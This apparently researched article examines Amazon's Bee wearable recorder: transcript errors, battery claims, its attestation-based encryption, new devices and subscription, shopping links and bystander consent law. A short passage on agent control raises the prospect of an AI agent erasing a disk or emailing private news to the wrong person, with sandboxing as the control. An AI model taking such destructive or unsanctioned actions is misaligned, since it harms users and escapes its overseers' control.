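TechCrunch tested a Pioneer in 2026 and found passages missing from the transcript. Its reporter also had to label speakers by hand. Speaker labelling is the only fault that appears in tests from both before and after the sale, and it is among the most damaging.

It is harder to tell whether the missing passages are a new problem. Song complained about things the app had added and did not complain about omissions, but gaps are hard to notice without another record of the conversation, so the Pioneer may always have dropped passages.

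It is also unclear whether Bee still mistakes television for events in the wearer's life. Nobody seems to have repeated Song's month of ordinary wear since Amazon took over, and a test made up mainly of interviews or meetings would not reveal the problem. Language models improved greatly between early 2025 and autumn 2026, so the summaries are probably better. But a better model can't do much with a transcript that attributes a waiter's words to the wearer.

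Bee deletes audio, which protects privacy but also means that an owner who doubts a sentence cannot play back the recording to check it. This hardly matters for a shopping list, but a journalist checking a quotation or a patient trying to remember a dose would need another recording or would have to ask again.

The export tool makes it easy to test Bee's transcription properly. Somebody could record a week of meetings separately, with everyone's agreement, then export Bee's transcripts and count where they differ from the recordings. They could also check Bee's claim to understand 40 languages, which none of these reviewers tested.

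### Seven days or three

A week has 168 hours, so Bee's claim of seven days, or more than 160 hours, taken literally means running day and night.

Reviewers often got less than seven days of battery life. Song's battery lasted between three and seven days, depending on how often she muted the device, and by the end she muted it a great deal. The Latent Space host who wore a Bee every day charged it about every three days. Seven days therefore seems possible, but mainly for people who leave the microphones off much of the time.

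The setting for how long a silence must last before the device stops listening probably also affects power use. A five-minute setting will probably save power every night, while a 24-hour setting may keep the device listening until morning. Bee does not say which setting it used for its figure.

A much lower battery life figure of one and a half to two days of continuous listening also circulates. The closest match is the 35 hours Zollo gave for an earlier version, before Bee redesigned the device to last a week. If the figure came from there, it describes different hardware. It did not come from Song or the Latent Space host.

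It might still be about right for someone who talks all day and never mutes the device, because no tester seems to have run down a Pioneer's battery on constant speech. A buyer who wears one normally can expect to charge it about twice a week.

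## How Bee encrypts conversations, and whom it asks users to trust

Bee's servers have to read a wearer's conversations to summarise them, but Amazon says nobody at the company can read them. Korshakov's 2026 talk is the most detailed public account of how this works.

### Ten million tokens a year

Korshakov said a typical wearer produces about ten million tokens a year. That is about 27,000 a day, or about 20,000 words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. At 150 words a minute, this is a little over two hours of speech, which seems believable for an ordinary day, since the device also picks up whoever the wearer is talking to.

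Sutin's estimate for himself, 200,000 to 250,000 tokens a day, can't be speech alone, because that much speech would take 17 to 21 hours of nonstop talking. He probably counted email and other text too, so Korshakov's figure is the better estimate of how much speech a device picks up.

A year of this is only about 40 megabytes of plain text, which somebody with access could copy in seconds. Korshakov thought one week was enough to learn "virtually everything" about a person, because people soon tell their friends and family extremely sensitive things. If he is right, deleting old conversations doesn't help much. The free plan that Bee introduced in October 2026 stores 14 days, twice as long as the week he thought was enough.

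### Why the sale made privacy harder

AWS's guarantee to Bee as an outside customer did not restrict Bee's own engineers, and a company's engineers can normally log in to the machines they run. After the sale, those engineers worked for Amazon, which also owns AWS. AWS's promise not to access Bee's machines therefore offered little reassurance to a user who worried about Amazon.

Korshakov said the servers had been easier to configure before the sale. In January 2026 Amazon described the protection Bee had added since the sale as a "new layer of privacy". That wording suggests that Bee's employees could technically have read transcripts before that protection was added, though there is no evidence that they did.

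*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit across networks, but that ordinary encryption leaves text readable in memory while an AI model processes it. A messaging service such as Signal avoids this problem because its servers only pass messages along, whereas Bee's servers have to process the text.

Bee also wants its software to keep working while the phone is offline, sometimes for days, without draining the phone's battery. Korshakov compared this to Claude Code, which went from making small edits on request to working for hours at a time. An assistant that goes through a month of conversations overnight needs the key to them the whole time. Bee therefore needed a way to give its servers the key temporarily without giving it to the people who run those servers.

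### How the key gets to the server

The key that unlocks the record of a Pioneer wearer's conversations originates on the wearer's phone, which keeps the only permanent copy of the key. According to Korshakov, neither the wearer nor Bee can switch the encryption off.

Before the phone releases the key, it requires proof, called attestation, of what software the server is running. In a typical system, the server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software at startup. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one letter of the code changed. The hardware signs the fingerprint with its own secret key, and the phone checks the signature.

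The phone also has to check that the fingerprint belongs to a version Bee has declared publicly. It looks for the version in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't rewrite without outsiders being able to tell. Bee uses Sigstore, an open-source system for signing and recording software releases, and anyone can look up the entries. If a Bee engineer set up a special version of the server to copy out the biopsy conversation, the phone should refuse to send the key unless the engineer had also added that version to the log.

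If the checks succeed, the phone sends the key to Bee's main server, which copies it to selected machines of the same kind. The phone can then go offline. All of these machines use confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps administrators from reading a program's memory while it runs.

Bee runs its AI models inside the same protected area, because the text would otherwise have to leave that area in readable form. In its early days as a startup, Bee also used models from OpenAI and Google. The current setup is more work for Bee and limits it to models it can host.

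The servers that run the models don't receive the key, but they hold the text being processed in readable form. Somebody who broke into one could perhaps read the biopsy conversation while a model was summarising it, but shouldn't be able to decrypt the rest of the woman's conversations from that year.

The copies of the key in server memory expire after seven days. Korshakov considered 24 hours too short because people sometimes go a day without opening their phones, and the assistant would then miss something. His reasoning implies that the phone renews the key whenever it reconnects. If so, the servers always have a working key for someone who uses Bee every day, and the limit makes little difference to that person. The limit mainly protects people who stop using Bee, because the servers should no longer be able to read their records a week after they stop wearing the wristband and opening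 the app.

Amazon limits its access to recordings more tightly for its Ring cameras. Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police* describes a system called TAKE (Throw Away the Key Encryption), which changes the video keys every five minutes and deletes Ring's copy of each key after 24 hours. This would be hard to do for Bee, because its assistant is supposed to answer questions about conversations from months earlier and needs a key to do so.

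Even Ring's version did not satisfy the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) says it might technically add a "speed bump" but falls far short of the privacy people should demand from home cameras. The objection seems to apply at least as strongly to Bee, because its servers can hold a usable key for longer. Ring customers who don't want Amazon to hold keys at all can still choose end-to-end encryption, but Korshakov described no such choice for Bee.

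### Who can change the software

The most direct way around these protections would be to change the software that receives the keys. Korshakov said Bee's goal was a system in which nobody inside Amazon could ship anything unnoticed. A separate Amazon team, or possibly several, manages the transparency log and signs its entries. Bee's apps and servers have that team's keys built in. These are presumably the public keys, which can check signatures but can't produce them.

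A Bee engineer therefore can't approve a release alone, and very senior employees have to sign off on changes. Korshakov thought this made it "virtually impossible" for his own team to slip something through at a company as big as Amazon. That is plausible, since large companies are slow, which makes it harder to push through a change unnoticed.

It is also inconvenient for a team that wants to release software often, so Bee splits the process in two:

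1. The team prepares a base image, which is the basic software for a server together with the tools that measure everything loaded onto it later.
2. For each release, the team records a manifest in the transparency log. The manifest specifies exactly what that server should run on top of the base image.

When a server starts, it verifies itself and receives a certificate, a digital identity document that it presents to anyone who connects. Bee puts the attestation documents and the proofs from the log inside the certificate. Bee issues these certificates privately because a public issuer would have to list them in the public logs that track website certificates.

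Korshakov did not make clear whether senior employees approve every manifest or mainly the base image. This matters because the manifest determines which program handles the biopsy conversation, and even a trustworthy base image would run a harmful program after measuring it accurately.

Bee wrote about 20,000 lines of code for the system, most of it to check attestation. An auditor could read all of it. The team used a memory-safe language, which prevents a common kind of bug where a program reads or overwrites memory it shouldn't. For everything else, the team relied on widely used software. Korshakov had worked at Telegram, a messaging app that built its own cryptography, and he called that practice questionable.

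Users have to trust more than these 20,000 lines. The operating system and the software that runs the AI models also handle readable text, and they are far larger. Korshakov acknowledged that software has bugs. Attestation can't detect them because it only proves which version a server is running. If that version has a flaw that leaks transcripts, the phone will approve it anyway.

### Could Amazon read the conversations anyway?

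If the system works as described, it stops casual snooping. A curious employee who opened the database would find only encrypted text, unlike the Ring employee who once watched customers' videos. This is probably the most valuable part of the design for most users, because it protects them without relying on everyone with access to behave well.

The protection is weaker against Amazon acting as a company. Bee's engineers, the team that signs releases and the senior employees who approve them all work for Amazon. They could approve a version that copied out transcripts if Amazon's leadership wanted one. The new version would have to appear in the log, but somebody outside Amazon would need to notice it and work out what it did, which a fingerprint alone doesn't show. Korshakov's goal was that nobody could make such a change unnoticed, which is more modest than the claim on Bee's website that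 Amazon cannot get access.

The hardware may belong to Amazon as well. Korshakov said Bee runs on normal EC2 instances, the standard servers AWS rents out, but he didn't give details of the attestation method in the talk. AWS has its own attestation feature. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, an AWS article about a service that runs AI models, describes signed measurements from NitroTPM, a security component of AWS's server system. If Bee uses the same feature, its users are relying on Amazon's hardware to prove that Amazon isn't reading their conversations. That proof would not be independent, but it would still be worth something, because secretly tampering with a security component that many other customers depend on is much riskier than changing one team's server program.

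For comparison, a small company, sol pbc, makes a journal app that can send work to a protected server in Microsoft's cloud. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app first checks evidence signed with keys from the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA, neither of which runs the service, and sends nothing if any check fails.

A Bee user also has to trust the app, which performs the checks. A future version could skip them or send the key somewhere else. The built-in signing keys would not help if Bee changed the code that uses them. Sol pbc has the same problem but reduces it by building the expected values into an open-source release. Jer and extro point out that sol pbc can't change what its app accepts without visibly shipping everyone a new version.

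The phone is a weak point because it holds the permanent key and displays the conversations in readable form. A partner who knows the passcode can read them without breaking any encryption, and spyware could do the same. Bee's servers cannot prevent either.

In its privacy notice, Amazon says it releases personal information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law. If the encryption works, an order for someone's stored conversations should produce account details and text that Amazon can't decrypt. The design would not prevent Amazon from complying with an order to alter the software so that it captures one person's future conversations, but it would force Amazon to record the altered version publicly. In a divorce or an employment dispute, the other side's lawyers would probably ask the wearer, not Amazon, for the transcripts.

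Bee can't protect data that users export, either. A copy made with `bee sync` is only as safe as the laptop that stores it. Amazon itself receives any data shared with its shop, though Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon's new AI devices can listen to conversations* that users have to opt in to this sharing.

Encryption also doesn't restrain an AI agent that has permission to use the data. After the talk, an audience member asked what would stop an agent from erasing a hard drive. Korshakov said his team had tried several ways to control agents and only sandboxing had worked, meaning confining an agent to an environment where it lacks the means to do harm. He compared this to the brain's inability to stop the heart at will. A sandbox can help prevent an agent from wiping a disk, but an agent that is allowed to send email can still send the biopsy news to the wrong person.

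Bee's promise never to store audio depends on the same system, because users can't see whether a server deletes their recordings. Attestation can show which program handled the audio, and an auditor can then check whether that program saves it.

### What outsiders can check

At the time of the talk, members of the public could confirm that a version was in the log but had to rely on Bee's account of what that version did. Korshakov said the attestation method was too complicated to explain on stage and that Bee would publish the details at some point. He also said that Bee works with well-known audit firms "all the time" and can give them any version it has ever deployed, so they can trace a weakness to the release that introduced it. Bee did not publish the audits.

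By early October 2026, Amazon's AI news page listed an explainer on the design, under the name Bee Private Compute. In the summary, Amazon says Bee encrypts transcripts, summaries and to-dos "with keys only you control". This slightly overstates the user's control, since Bee's servers hold working copies of the key for up to seven days at a time.

To test the claim, security researchers would need the full protocol, the auditors' findings, and either the server's source code or some other way to connect a fingerprint in the log with what the program does. Other companies are starting to disclose this kind of information. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells a similar protected service to businesses, plans to make its serving software open source so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data, Kerner reports. Sol pbc published a security paper in November 2026 that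 includes the gaps it knows about. Amazon has far more money than either company, and Bee handles more intimate material than most business software, so it seems fair to hold Bee to at least the same standard.

### The privacy notice

Bee's legal terms promise far less protection than the engineering Korshakov described. The general notice on Bee's privacy page, which Amazon last updated on 30 June 2026, says the company works to protect personal information "during transmission" by encrypting it. The notice also lets Amazon use personal information to develop generative AI models.

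Korshakov's design is also meant to make unnecessary the sharing with outside AI services that BGR found in Bee's September 2025 notice.

The notice and the design don't strictly conflict, because the encryption can prevent uses that the notice permits. If the encryption works, Amazon can't train a model on the biopsy conversation, even if the notice allows it. But if Amazon later weakened the encryption, the notice would mainly protect conversations from before the change.

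Amazon's advertising may give users more legal protection than its privacy notice. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy, and Amazon has said several times, in plain words, that it can't read Bee's transcripts. A regulator could hold Amazon to that claim more easily than to a notice written to cover many different products and services, from doorbells to groceries.

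In the notice, Amazon also lists device metrics, such as when a device is in use, among the information it collects automatically. Korshakov's talk dealt with the content of conversations and did not mention hiding this kind of data. Amazon might therefore be able to tell that someone's Bee was active at 3 a.m., even if it couldn't tell what anyone said.

### The version that would not need a server

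A Bee that ran entirely on the phone would avoid most of these problems. TechCrunch's review, *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* (2026), says that Bee had apparently demonstrated such a version to the YouTuber Becca Farsace. It may have been the experimental iPhone version that Sutin described in early 2025. The reviewer might have considered buying a Bee that worked this way, but as of May 2026 Amazon had not given an update on the plan.

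With a local version, the phone would not need to check a server or lend it a key, and Amazon would have no conversations to hand over. Users would still have to trust the app and look after the phone, and their exported copies would be no safer than they are now.

They would also lose some of what Bee is trying to build. The phone would have to run all the models itself, using the battery that Korshakov wanted to spare, and the assistant would stop whenever the phone was off. Older phones might not be able to run the models at all. Sol pbc faces the same trade-off and prefers local processing, offering its cloud service to people whose computers are too old to run the model, according to jer and extro. Bee instead sends every ordinary customer's conversations to the cloud. That makes sense for someone who wants an assistant to work through the night, but people who only want meeting summaries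 take on the same risks for a feature they may never use.

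## October 2026: Bee Frontier, Bee Eclipse and the Bee Pro subscription

On 15 October 2026, Amazon announced Bee's first new hardware since the acquisition, along with the paid plan that the founders had been discussing since early 2025. Amazon (2026) introduced Bee Frontier, a wristband that succeeds the Pioneer, and Bee Eclipse, a device about the size of a credit card that attaches to the back of a phone. Frontier went on sale the same day. Amazon said only that Eclipse would be "available soon", according to Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*.

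In the table below, the Pioneer's details come from Bee's product page and the others from Amazon's announcement and Rao's report.

| | Bee Pioneer | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Wristband or clip | Wristband or clip | Magnetic card for the back of a phone |
| Price | $49.99 | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Claimed battery life | 7 days | Up to 7 days | More than 21 days |
| Water resistance | Light splashes only | IP67 | No rating given |
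| Colours | Yellow and black bands | Onyx, Lavender, Sage | Silver, Midnight, Honey, Blush |
| Availability | United States only | On sale since 15 October 2026 | No date announced |

Frontier costs 50% more than the Pioneer and does much the same job. Like the Pioneer, it has two microphones, one button and a USB-C port, with no screen or health sensors. Amazon claims the same week of battery life. Amazon also advertises "dual microphones with advanced noise filtering", but Bee used exactly the same words for the Pioneer, so they are not evidence that Frontier picks up speech better in a noisy restaurant.

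The clearest improvement is the IP67 rating, which means the device keeps out dust and should survive half an hour under a metre of fresh water. Bee told Pioneer owners not to wear theirs in the shower. Water resistance matters because somebody who takes a wristband off every morning will sometimes forget to put it back on.

According to Bee's help page, the app now runs on Android 13 and newer in the United States, with the same core features as on the iPhone. The older product page, which describes the Android app as an early access build, is probably out of date.

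### A card for phone calls

Eclipse suits people who don't want to wear a device. According to *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say* (Romero, 2026), it fits phones with MagSafe, Apple's system of built-in magnets, or Qi2, a similar standard that some Android phones use.

Eclipse's main advantage over a wristband is in phone calls. Amazon says it can process both sides of a call as well as conversations in person (EconoTimes, *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse*, 2026). A Frontier would normally pick up only its wearer's side unless the phone was on speaker. In Amazon's example, the user plans a holiday with relatives by phone, and the app then has a note of everyone's arrival times and favourite restaurants. The user has to switch Eclipse on, and it prompts them to ask the other people for permission.

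Eclipse sticks onto a phone but has its own microphone, so incoming calls don't interrupt it. Bee's founders had found that calls interrupted their phone app, which was part of the reason they built the Pioneer. In its description of Eclipse, Amazon doesn't explain how the device picks up the other person's voice when the phone is against the user's ear.

Attaching Eclipse to the phone also has drawbacks. It sits where a magnetic charger or wallet would go, and a phone spends much of the day in a pocket or bag, where cloth muffles speech. A wristband is probably better for someone who wants a record of the whole day.

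Rao attributes Eclipse's longer battery life to its larger size. Usage could also explain part of the difference, because a device used only for a few calls will last much longer than one that listens all day. Amazon doesn't give the listening hours behind either figure. Pioneer testers who wore the device every day got as little as three days of battery life instead of the promised seven. If Eclipse fell short by the same proportion, it would still last about nine days.

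Amazon had not set a release date for Eclipse by 19 October, EconoTimes reported, and the device does not seem to have gone on sale by early December. Nobody seems to have published a hands-on review, so the claims about its battery life and call handling come only from Amazon.

### What works without paying

A Frontier works without a subscription, and every customer gets conversation summaries, recaps and 14 days of memory. Almost everything else requires Bee Pro, which costs $11.99 a month or $99.99 a year after a free 30-day trial.

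Rao and EconoTimes list these features under Bee Pro:

- suggested tasks
- summaries and memories beyond the 14-day limit
- the chat assistant
- daily memories, which are accounts of the user's day
- summary templates, for example for lectures, care plans or brainstorms
- the new desktop app, for reading all this on a computer
- connections to Gmail, Google Calendar, Microsoft Outlook, Alexa+ and Amazon.com

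EconoTimes reports that customers need Bee Pro to get suggested tasks. This is the most surprising item in the subscription, because Bee has turned remarks into to-dos since its first device, and Amazon's announcement presents this as a basic part of what Bee does. CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026) also lists suggested to-dos among the new devices' features. If a Frontier owner without Pro tells a colleague, "I'll send the budget by Friday," the promise may appear in the summary of that conversation, but the owner has to read the summary and notice it.

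Amazon has kept the subscription price almost exactly where Zollo planned it in early 2025, but more of the product now requires a subscription. In *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices*, Low (2026) calls the hardware cheap but warns that buyers will need Pro to make the most of it.

Bee says the subscriptions help pay for the AI services behind these features. That is reasonable, since the startup had no monthly income to cover its computing costs.

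The table shows what a buyer would pay in the first year, before tax.

| | Device only | Pro, 12 monthly payments | Pro, 11 payments after the free month | Pro, paid yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | $74.99 | $218.87 | $206.88 | $174.98 |
| Bee Eclipse | $99.99 | $243.87 | $231.88 | $199.98 |

Without the trial or the yearly discount, the first year costs about $219 with a Frontier and $244 with an Eclipse. After seven monthly payments, a Frontier owner has spent more on the subscription than on the device. The yearly plan saves about $44, but it commits the buyer to a product that many people may stop wearing after a few weeks. On either plan, Bee is far cheaper than the Humane AI Pin.

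The free plan could be enough for somebody who wants notes from last week's meetings, but it is of little use for recalling conversations from months ago. Bee's advertising emphasizes recalling older conversations, and customers on its website describe the device as an extended or second memory.

Neither Rao nor EconoTimes explains what happens to a free customer's conversation on the fifteenth day. Bee might delete it, or hide it until the customer pays. The difference matters to someone whose trial has just ended, because they will have a month of memories but can see only about half of them. It also matters for privacy, because a free customer might assume Bee has deleted old conversations when it has only hidden them. If free customers can use Bee's export command, `bee sync`, they could get around the limit by copying their record to a computer every two weeks, but neither report lists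 the command under either plan.

### People who already had a Pioneer

Bee says in a note on its help site that people who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep "the same feature set you have always had, for free". For most of them, this should include suggested to-dos, the chat assistant and the connections to Gmail and Google Calendar. A new customer would pay up to $143.88 a year for a plan with these features. An old Pioneer is therefore a better deal than a new Frontier for anyone who doesn't need the Frontier's water resistance.

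New features are part of Bee Pro even for these customers, and Bee gives the desktop app as its example. The same presumably applies to the Alexa+ and Amazon.com connections, since Bee introduced them on the same day, but the note doesn't mention them.

It also doesn't cover what happens when a Pioneer breaks. The owner might keep the free features after buying a Frontier, because Bee ties its service to an account and lets people move between devices. But Bee's wording refers to people who purchased a Pioneer, and Bee could read that as covering only that device. Owners planning to upgrade may want to ask Bee first.

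### Ten days with a Frontier

*Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026), the fullest hands-on account of the new wristband so far, is very favourable. Siegler describes buying one almost on a whim and being "honestly shocked" at how well it worked. The review appeared on 25 October, so the test lasted ten days at most.

Siegler trained the app on one voice, as every new owner does. The app then identified the other family members by name, without reference recordings of their voices. This is encouraging, because speaker labelling was the one fault that testers found in the Pioneer both before and after the sale. But a family at home is an easy case, because the same few people talk every day and call each other by name. Siegler doesn't describe a harder test, such as the restaurant table that confused Song's Pioneer, or mention whether the television caused any trouble.

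One episode took place among strangers, when a hotel charged Siegler for a drink at the bar that Siegler had not ordered. Bee had picked up the conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched Siegler's memory. This is a good example of what the device is for, since few people would write down what they said to a bartender. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because it covers only one conversation and the only check on the summary was Siegler's memory. Bee deletes the audio, so the hotel could not have checked the summary against a recording.

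Siegler also writes that Bee can make both a recording and a summary. Amazon has repeatedly said that Bee never stores audio, so Siegler probably meant the transcript.

The review calls the summaries "Maybe not 100% accurate" but good enough as an aid to memory. It doesn't count errors, so it can't be compared directly with Song's month of fact-checking. Still, the ten-day test produced no story as strange as the invented patient in Louisiana, which is some evidence that the software has improved. It is impossible to tell how much of that improvement is due to the new hardware, because the Pioneer uses the same service.

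Another reason for caution about early reviews is that new customers get a one-month trial of Bee Pro, so Siegler was almost certainly testing the paid version. The review praises the suggested actions, which customers lose after the trial unless they subscribe. The first Frontier buyers' trials ended in mid-November, and nobody seems to have published a review of the free plan on its own.

The customer comments on Bee's website don't show how well Frontier works, because they date from between January and 13 October, before it went on sale. Bee also chose which ones to display. They are more useful as a guide to who likes the product. One hearing-impaired customer calls the device one of the most helpful tools in daily life, and another, who has an attention disorder, uses it to keep track of things they would forget. Such customers may find even an imperfect record far more useful than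 having none.

### Asking Alexa about a meeting

Bee Pro subscribers can connect Bee to Alexa+ and then, for example, ask an Echo speaker for a summary of that afternoon's meeting. Bee's website suggests asking "What are my Bee to-dos?", and Amazon gives the example of asking for the name of a book that a friend recommended.

The connection to Alexa+ is convenient and fixes a weakness in the original design. The Pioneer has no speaker, so its owner had to take out a phone to find out what it had noted. But to read a meeting summary aloud, Alexa has to receive it as readable text. The summary therefore leaves Bee's encrypted system, unless Amazon has built a similarly protected one for Alexa+. Amazon doesn't mention one in its description of the connection.

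Amazon also doesn't say there whether Alexa keeps a copy of the summary it reads out. Amazon may well keep the customer's question, since its general privacy notice lists voice recordings among the things customers can look up in their accounts.

A more ordinary risk is that other people in the house could ask Alexa about the wearer's conversations. An Echo answers whoever talks to it, and Amazon's description of the connection doesn't cover whether Alexa checks who is asking. A teenager who asks for a parent's Bee insights might learn about a job loss or a birthday present. People who share a home may want to find out whether Alexa makes this check before they turn the connection on.

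### From dish soap to Amazon's homepage

The connection to Amazon.com raises harder questions about using conversations to recommend products. Amazon's announcement mentions a customer who says they need to buy dish soap. If that customer has connected Bee to Amazon.com, dish soap could appear among the product recommendations on Amazon's homepage and in the Bee apps. TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go* included a dry "of course" in response to the idea of a listening device that makes shopping easier.

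Amazon has not published a list of what Bee sends to the shop. To recommend dish soap to the right person on the homepage, the shop needs at least the customer's account and some sign that this customer might want dish soap. The most careful design would be for Bee's servers to extract the product from the conversation and send only the product and the account, so that the shop would never receive the rest of the conversation.

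At the other extreme, Bee could give the shop whole summaries and let the shop's software search them for things to sell. Amazon's descriptions fit either design. Its announcement refers to "items you mention", which suggests that Bee shares close to the minimum. Bee's website refers to "insights from your life", which could cover much more. Under that broader reading, a customer who mentions a baby due in May might see suggestions for a pram without having mentioned one.

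Even a single product name may reveal a secret if somebody has mentioned a pregnancy test, incontinence pads or a book on divorce. The risk is greater when several people share an Amazon account and see the same homepage. Over a year, a list of everything somebody has said they need would give Amazon a fairly detailed picture of their health and family life.

The suggestions could also be wrong in ways familiar from the Pioneer. A recommendation might come from an advert playing in the background or a guest's remark about a rash. Usually this would only be annoying, but it would be worse if the shop stored the mistake as a fact about the customer.

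### What the customer agrees to

Bee's website says, "Not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." Bishop reported that sharing with the shop is opt-in, so the connection to the shop is consistent with that promise, read literally. Customers who never turn on the connection keep their protection, as do those on the free plan, who can't turn it on.

"Share" is a poor description of this arrangement because people usually know what they are sharing, whereas these customers agree once, before the conversations happen, and software then selects the parts that matter to a shop. A customer who agrees in October because of dish soap is unlikely to remember that decision in February when talking to a sister about her miscarriage. The public descriptions don't make clear whether permission also covers earlier conversations, or whether customers can exclude subjects such as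 health.

Once information reaches the shop, Amazon's general privacy notice matters more than Bee's encryption. In the notice, Amazon says it uses personal information to recommend products, show adverts based on people's interests and develop generative AI models. Its list of purposes makes no exception for information from Bee. Amazon also says it doesn't use information that personally identifies someone to display these adverts, and doesn't give advertising companies people's specific purchases or searches. It doesn't say how it would treat a product that somebody only mentioned aloud.

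These terms are hard to reconcile with what Bee told Pioneer buyers. On the Pioneer's product page, Bee answers a question about selling data or using it to train AI with "Absolutely not", and commits to "No AI model training with your data" and "No selling or monetizing your data". The page also mentions a Black Friday sale, which suggests Bee was still making these commitments after it joined Amazon.

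Amazon makes money when a shopping suggestion leads to a purchase, and "monetizing" is a reasonable word for that, even though Amazon could fairly say that a customer who asks for suggestions has agreed to them. The training commitment has a similar gap, because Bee's encryption can't protect a detail that has already gone to the shop, where Amazon's notice allows it to be used for training. Amazon could close the gap by adding one sentence to the notice to extend Bee's commitments to all data from a Bee device.

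Customers who change their minds may not be able to fully undo the sharing. Amazon said in January that Bee customers can delete transcripts and summaries at any time. That covers what Bee stores, but Amazon has not made clear whether deleting a conversation also deletes the information the shop drew from it. There is some reason for doubt, since Amazon says in its general notice that it usually keeps a copy of the earlier version when customers update their information. Customers can remove unwanted suggestions on the Improve Your Recommendations page, but it is unclear whether the page shows which ones came from Bee.

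An independent audit could answer much of this, and Trail of Bits, a security firm hired by Amazon, has already audited one part of the system, Bee Private Compute, which is Amazon's name for Bee's encryption design. The firm found 21 issues, EconoTimes reports. In a report dated 9 September 2026, after Amazon had worked on fixes, Trail of Bits classified 17 as resolved, two as partly resolved and two as unresolved. EconoTimes doesn't describe the remaining issues, so it's unclear how serious they are.

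Trail of Bits also recommended separate audits of Bee's connections to other services, and of the sandbox that confines its AI agents, once Amazon enabled them for regular users. Five weeks later, Amazon began selling connections to Alexa+ and its own shop as part of Bee Pro. It does not seem to have published a follow-up audit. Customers would learn more from an audit that listed exactly what leaves Bee's servers when somebody mentions a product such as dish soap than from any promise Amazon has made so far.

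## The people being recorded: consent, indicator lights and the law

The person who buys a Bee controls its settings and permissions. A friend across the table has no Bee account and hasn't agreed to anything, but the friend's words go to the same servers and appear in the same transcript. Bee has offered several ways to address this problem since early 2025, most of which depend on the wearer making an effort on the friend's behalf.

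### "Bee only records you"

When Android Authority raised the objection in January 2025, the founders replied that Bee records only its user. Two microphones helped isolate the wearer's voice, and the software, once trained on that voice, supposedly focused only on the wearer's speech. Users could also set Bee to ignore everyone else completely, though it would then capture only one side of each conversation and its summaries would be less useful.

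The reply was misleading. Bee can't interpret "Yes, Thursday works" well unless it also picks up the question. Sutin told Magid, more accurately, that Bee used other people's speech as context but focused its summaries on the wearer. In Song's test, the software also picked up a waiter and apparently a stranger on a bus. The option to ignore other voices could protect such people, but only if the wearer accepted a worse product.

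In July 2025, the startup was still planning limits based on place and topic. The place limit could give strangers some protection, because a wearer could rule out a clinic or a support group once instead of having to remember the button each time. A topic limit does less for them, because the wearer picks the topics and the software has to process a sentence before it can tell what it is about.

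Entrepreneur described a plan to record only people who had given spoken consent. This was the best of these ideas for bystanders and probably the hardest to build. The device would already have to be listening to hear someone agree. It would then have to recognise that person's voice from then on, which means making some kind of voice profile of someone who isn't a customer. Amazon does not seem to have released the feature.

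### What a guest would notice

A guest who knows what the device is can ask the wearer to stop it with the button. The light is supposed to alert everyone else, but BGR pointed out that it isn't easy to see on a wrist. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), criticised recording lights and beeps more broadly in 2023, when discussing Meta's camera glasses. EPIC's *Meta's Smart Glasses Ignore Why Google Glass Failed* (2023) quotes her as saying "it would be shocking for a bystander to even notice it", let alone know what the signal meant. A guest who does notice the Bee's small light will probably assume the device is a fitness tracker, because it is shaped like one.

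Eclipse also has a light, but the device attaches to the back of a phone, so it is underneath when the phone is face up on a table. Someone at the other end of a call can't see the light at all.

Automatic shut-off depends on silence, which is rare at a dinner party. BGR gave the delay as 15 minutes and wasn't sure the device would ever stop while people near the wearer kept talking. The feature mostly keeps a forgotten device from running in an empty room.

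The newest of the four measures is a prompt that, according to Amazon, reminds users to get permission from the other people on a call each time they start a recording. It is the only measure that concerns the other person's agreement. The prompt makes sense for Eclipse, because a call has a clear beginning and a fixed set of people. It works badly for a wristband like Frontier, which someone can switch on at breakfast and wear while talking to a dozen people before dinner. Amazon's description mentions only "call participants".

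Jeff Williams, a former AWS security engineer who is now chief information security officer at Sigma360, objected the day after the launch that the prompt and the light reach the wearer, not the people being recorded (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*). Amazon pointed to the automatic shut-off and the reminders to ask permission. Neither answers his objection, since both still leave the people being recorded dependent on the wearer.

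Other designs would put less of the burden on guests. Limitless, a rival AI microphone, had a "consent mode" for new voices in 2024, but it was reportedly off by default. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*, called that default "a troubling signal". *See Me If You Can* (2026), an interview study with 18 wearers and bystanders of camera glasses, tested a system that protects bystanders unless they opt in. Takhshid (2024) argues in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* that the law should require "privacy frictions", features that make a device less convenient to use so that people nearby get notice and a chance to consent. Companies have a reason not to add these features voluntarily, because convenience is much of what they sell.

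### The same dinner in California and Texas

American law already requires consent, but how much depends on the state. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to intentionally intercept a private conversation. It makes a large exception, set out in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), for participants and anyone who has one participant's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong that people can sue over).

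Section 632 of California's penal code, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids using "an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential communication, including a face-to-face conversation, unless everyone involved consents. Violations are punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 each, imprisonment, or both. A conversation is confidential if one of the people in it can reasonably expect that nobody is listening in, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Recording Law*.

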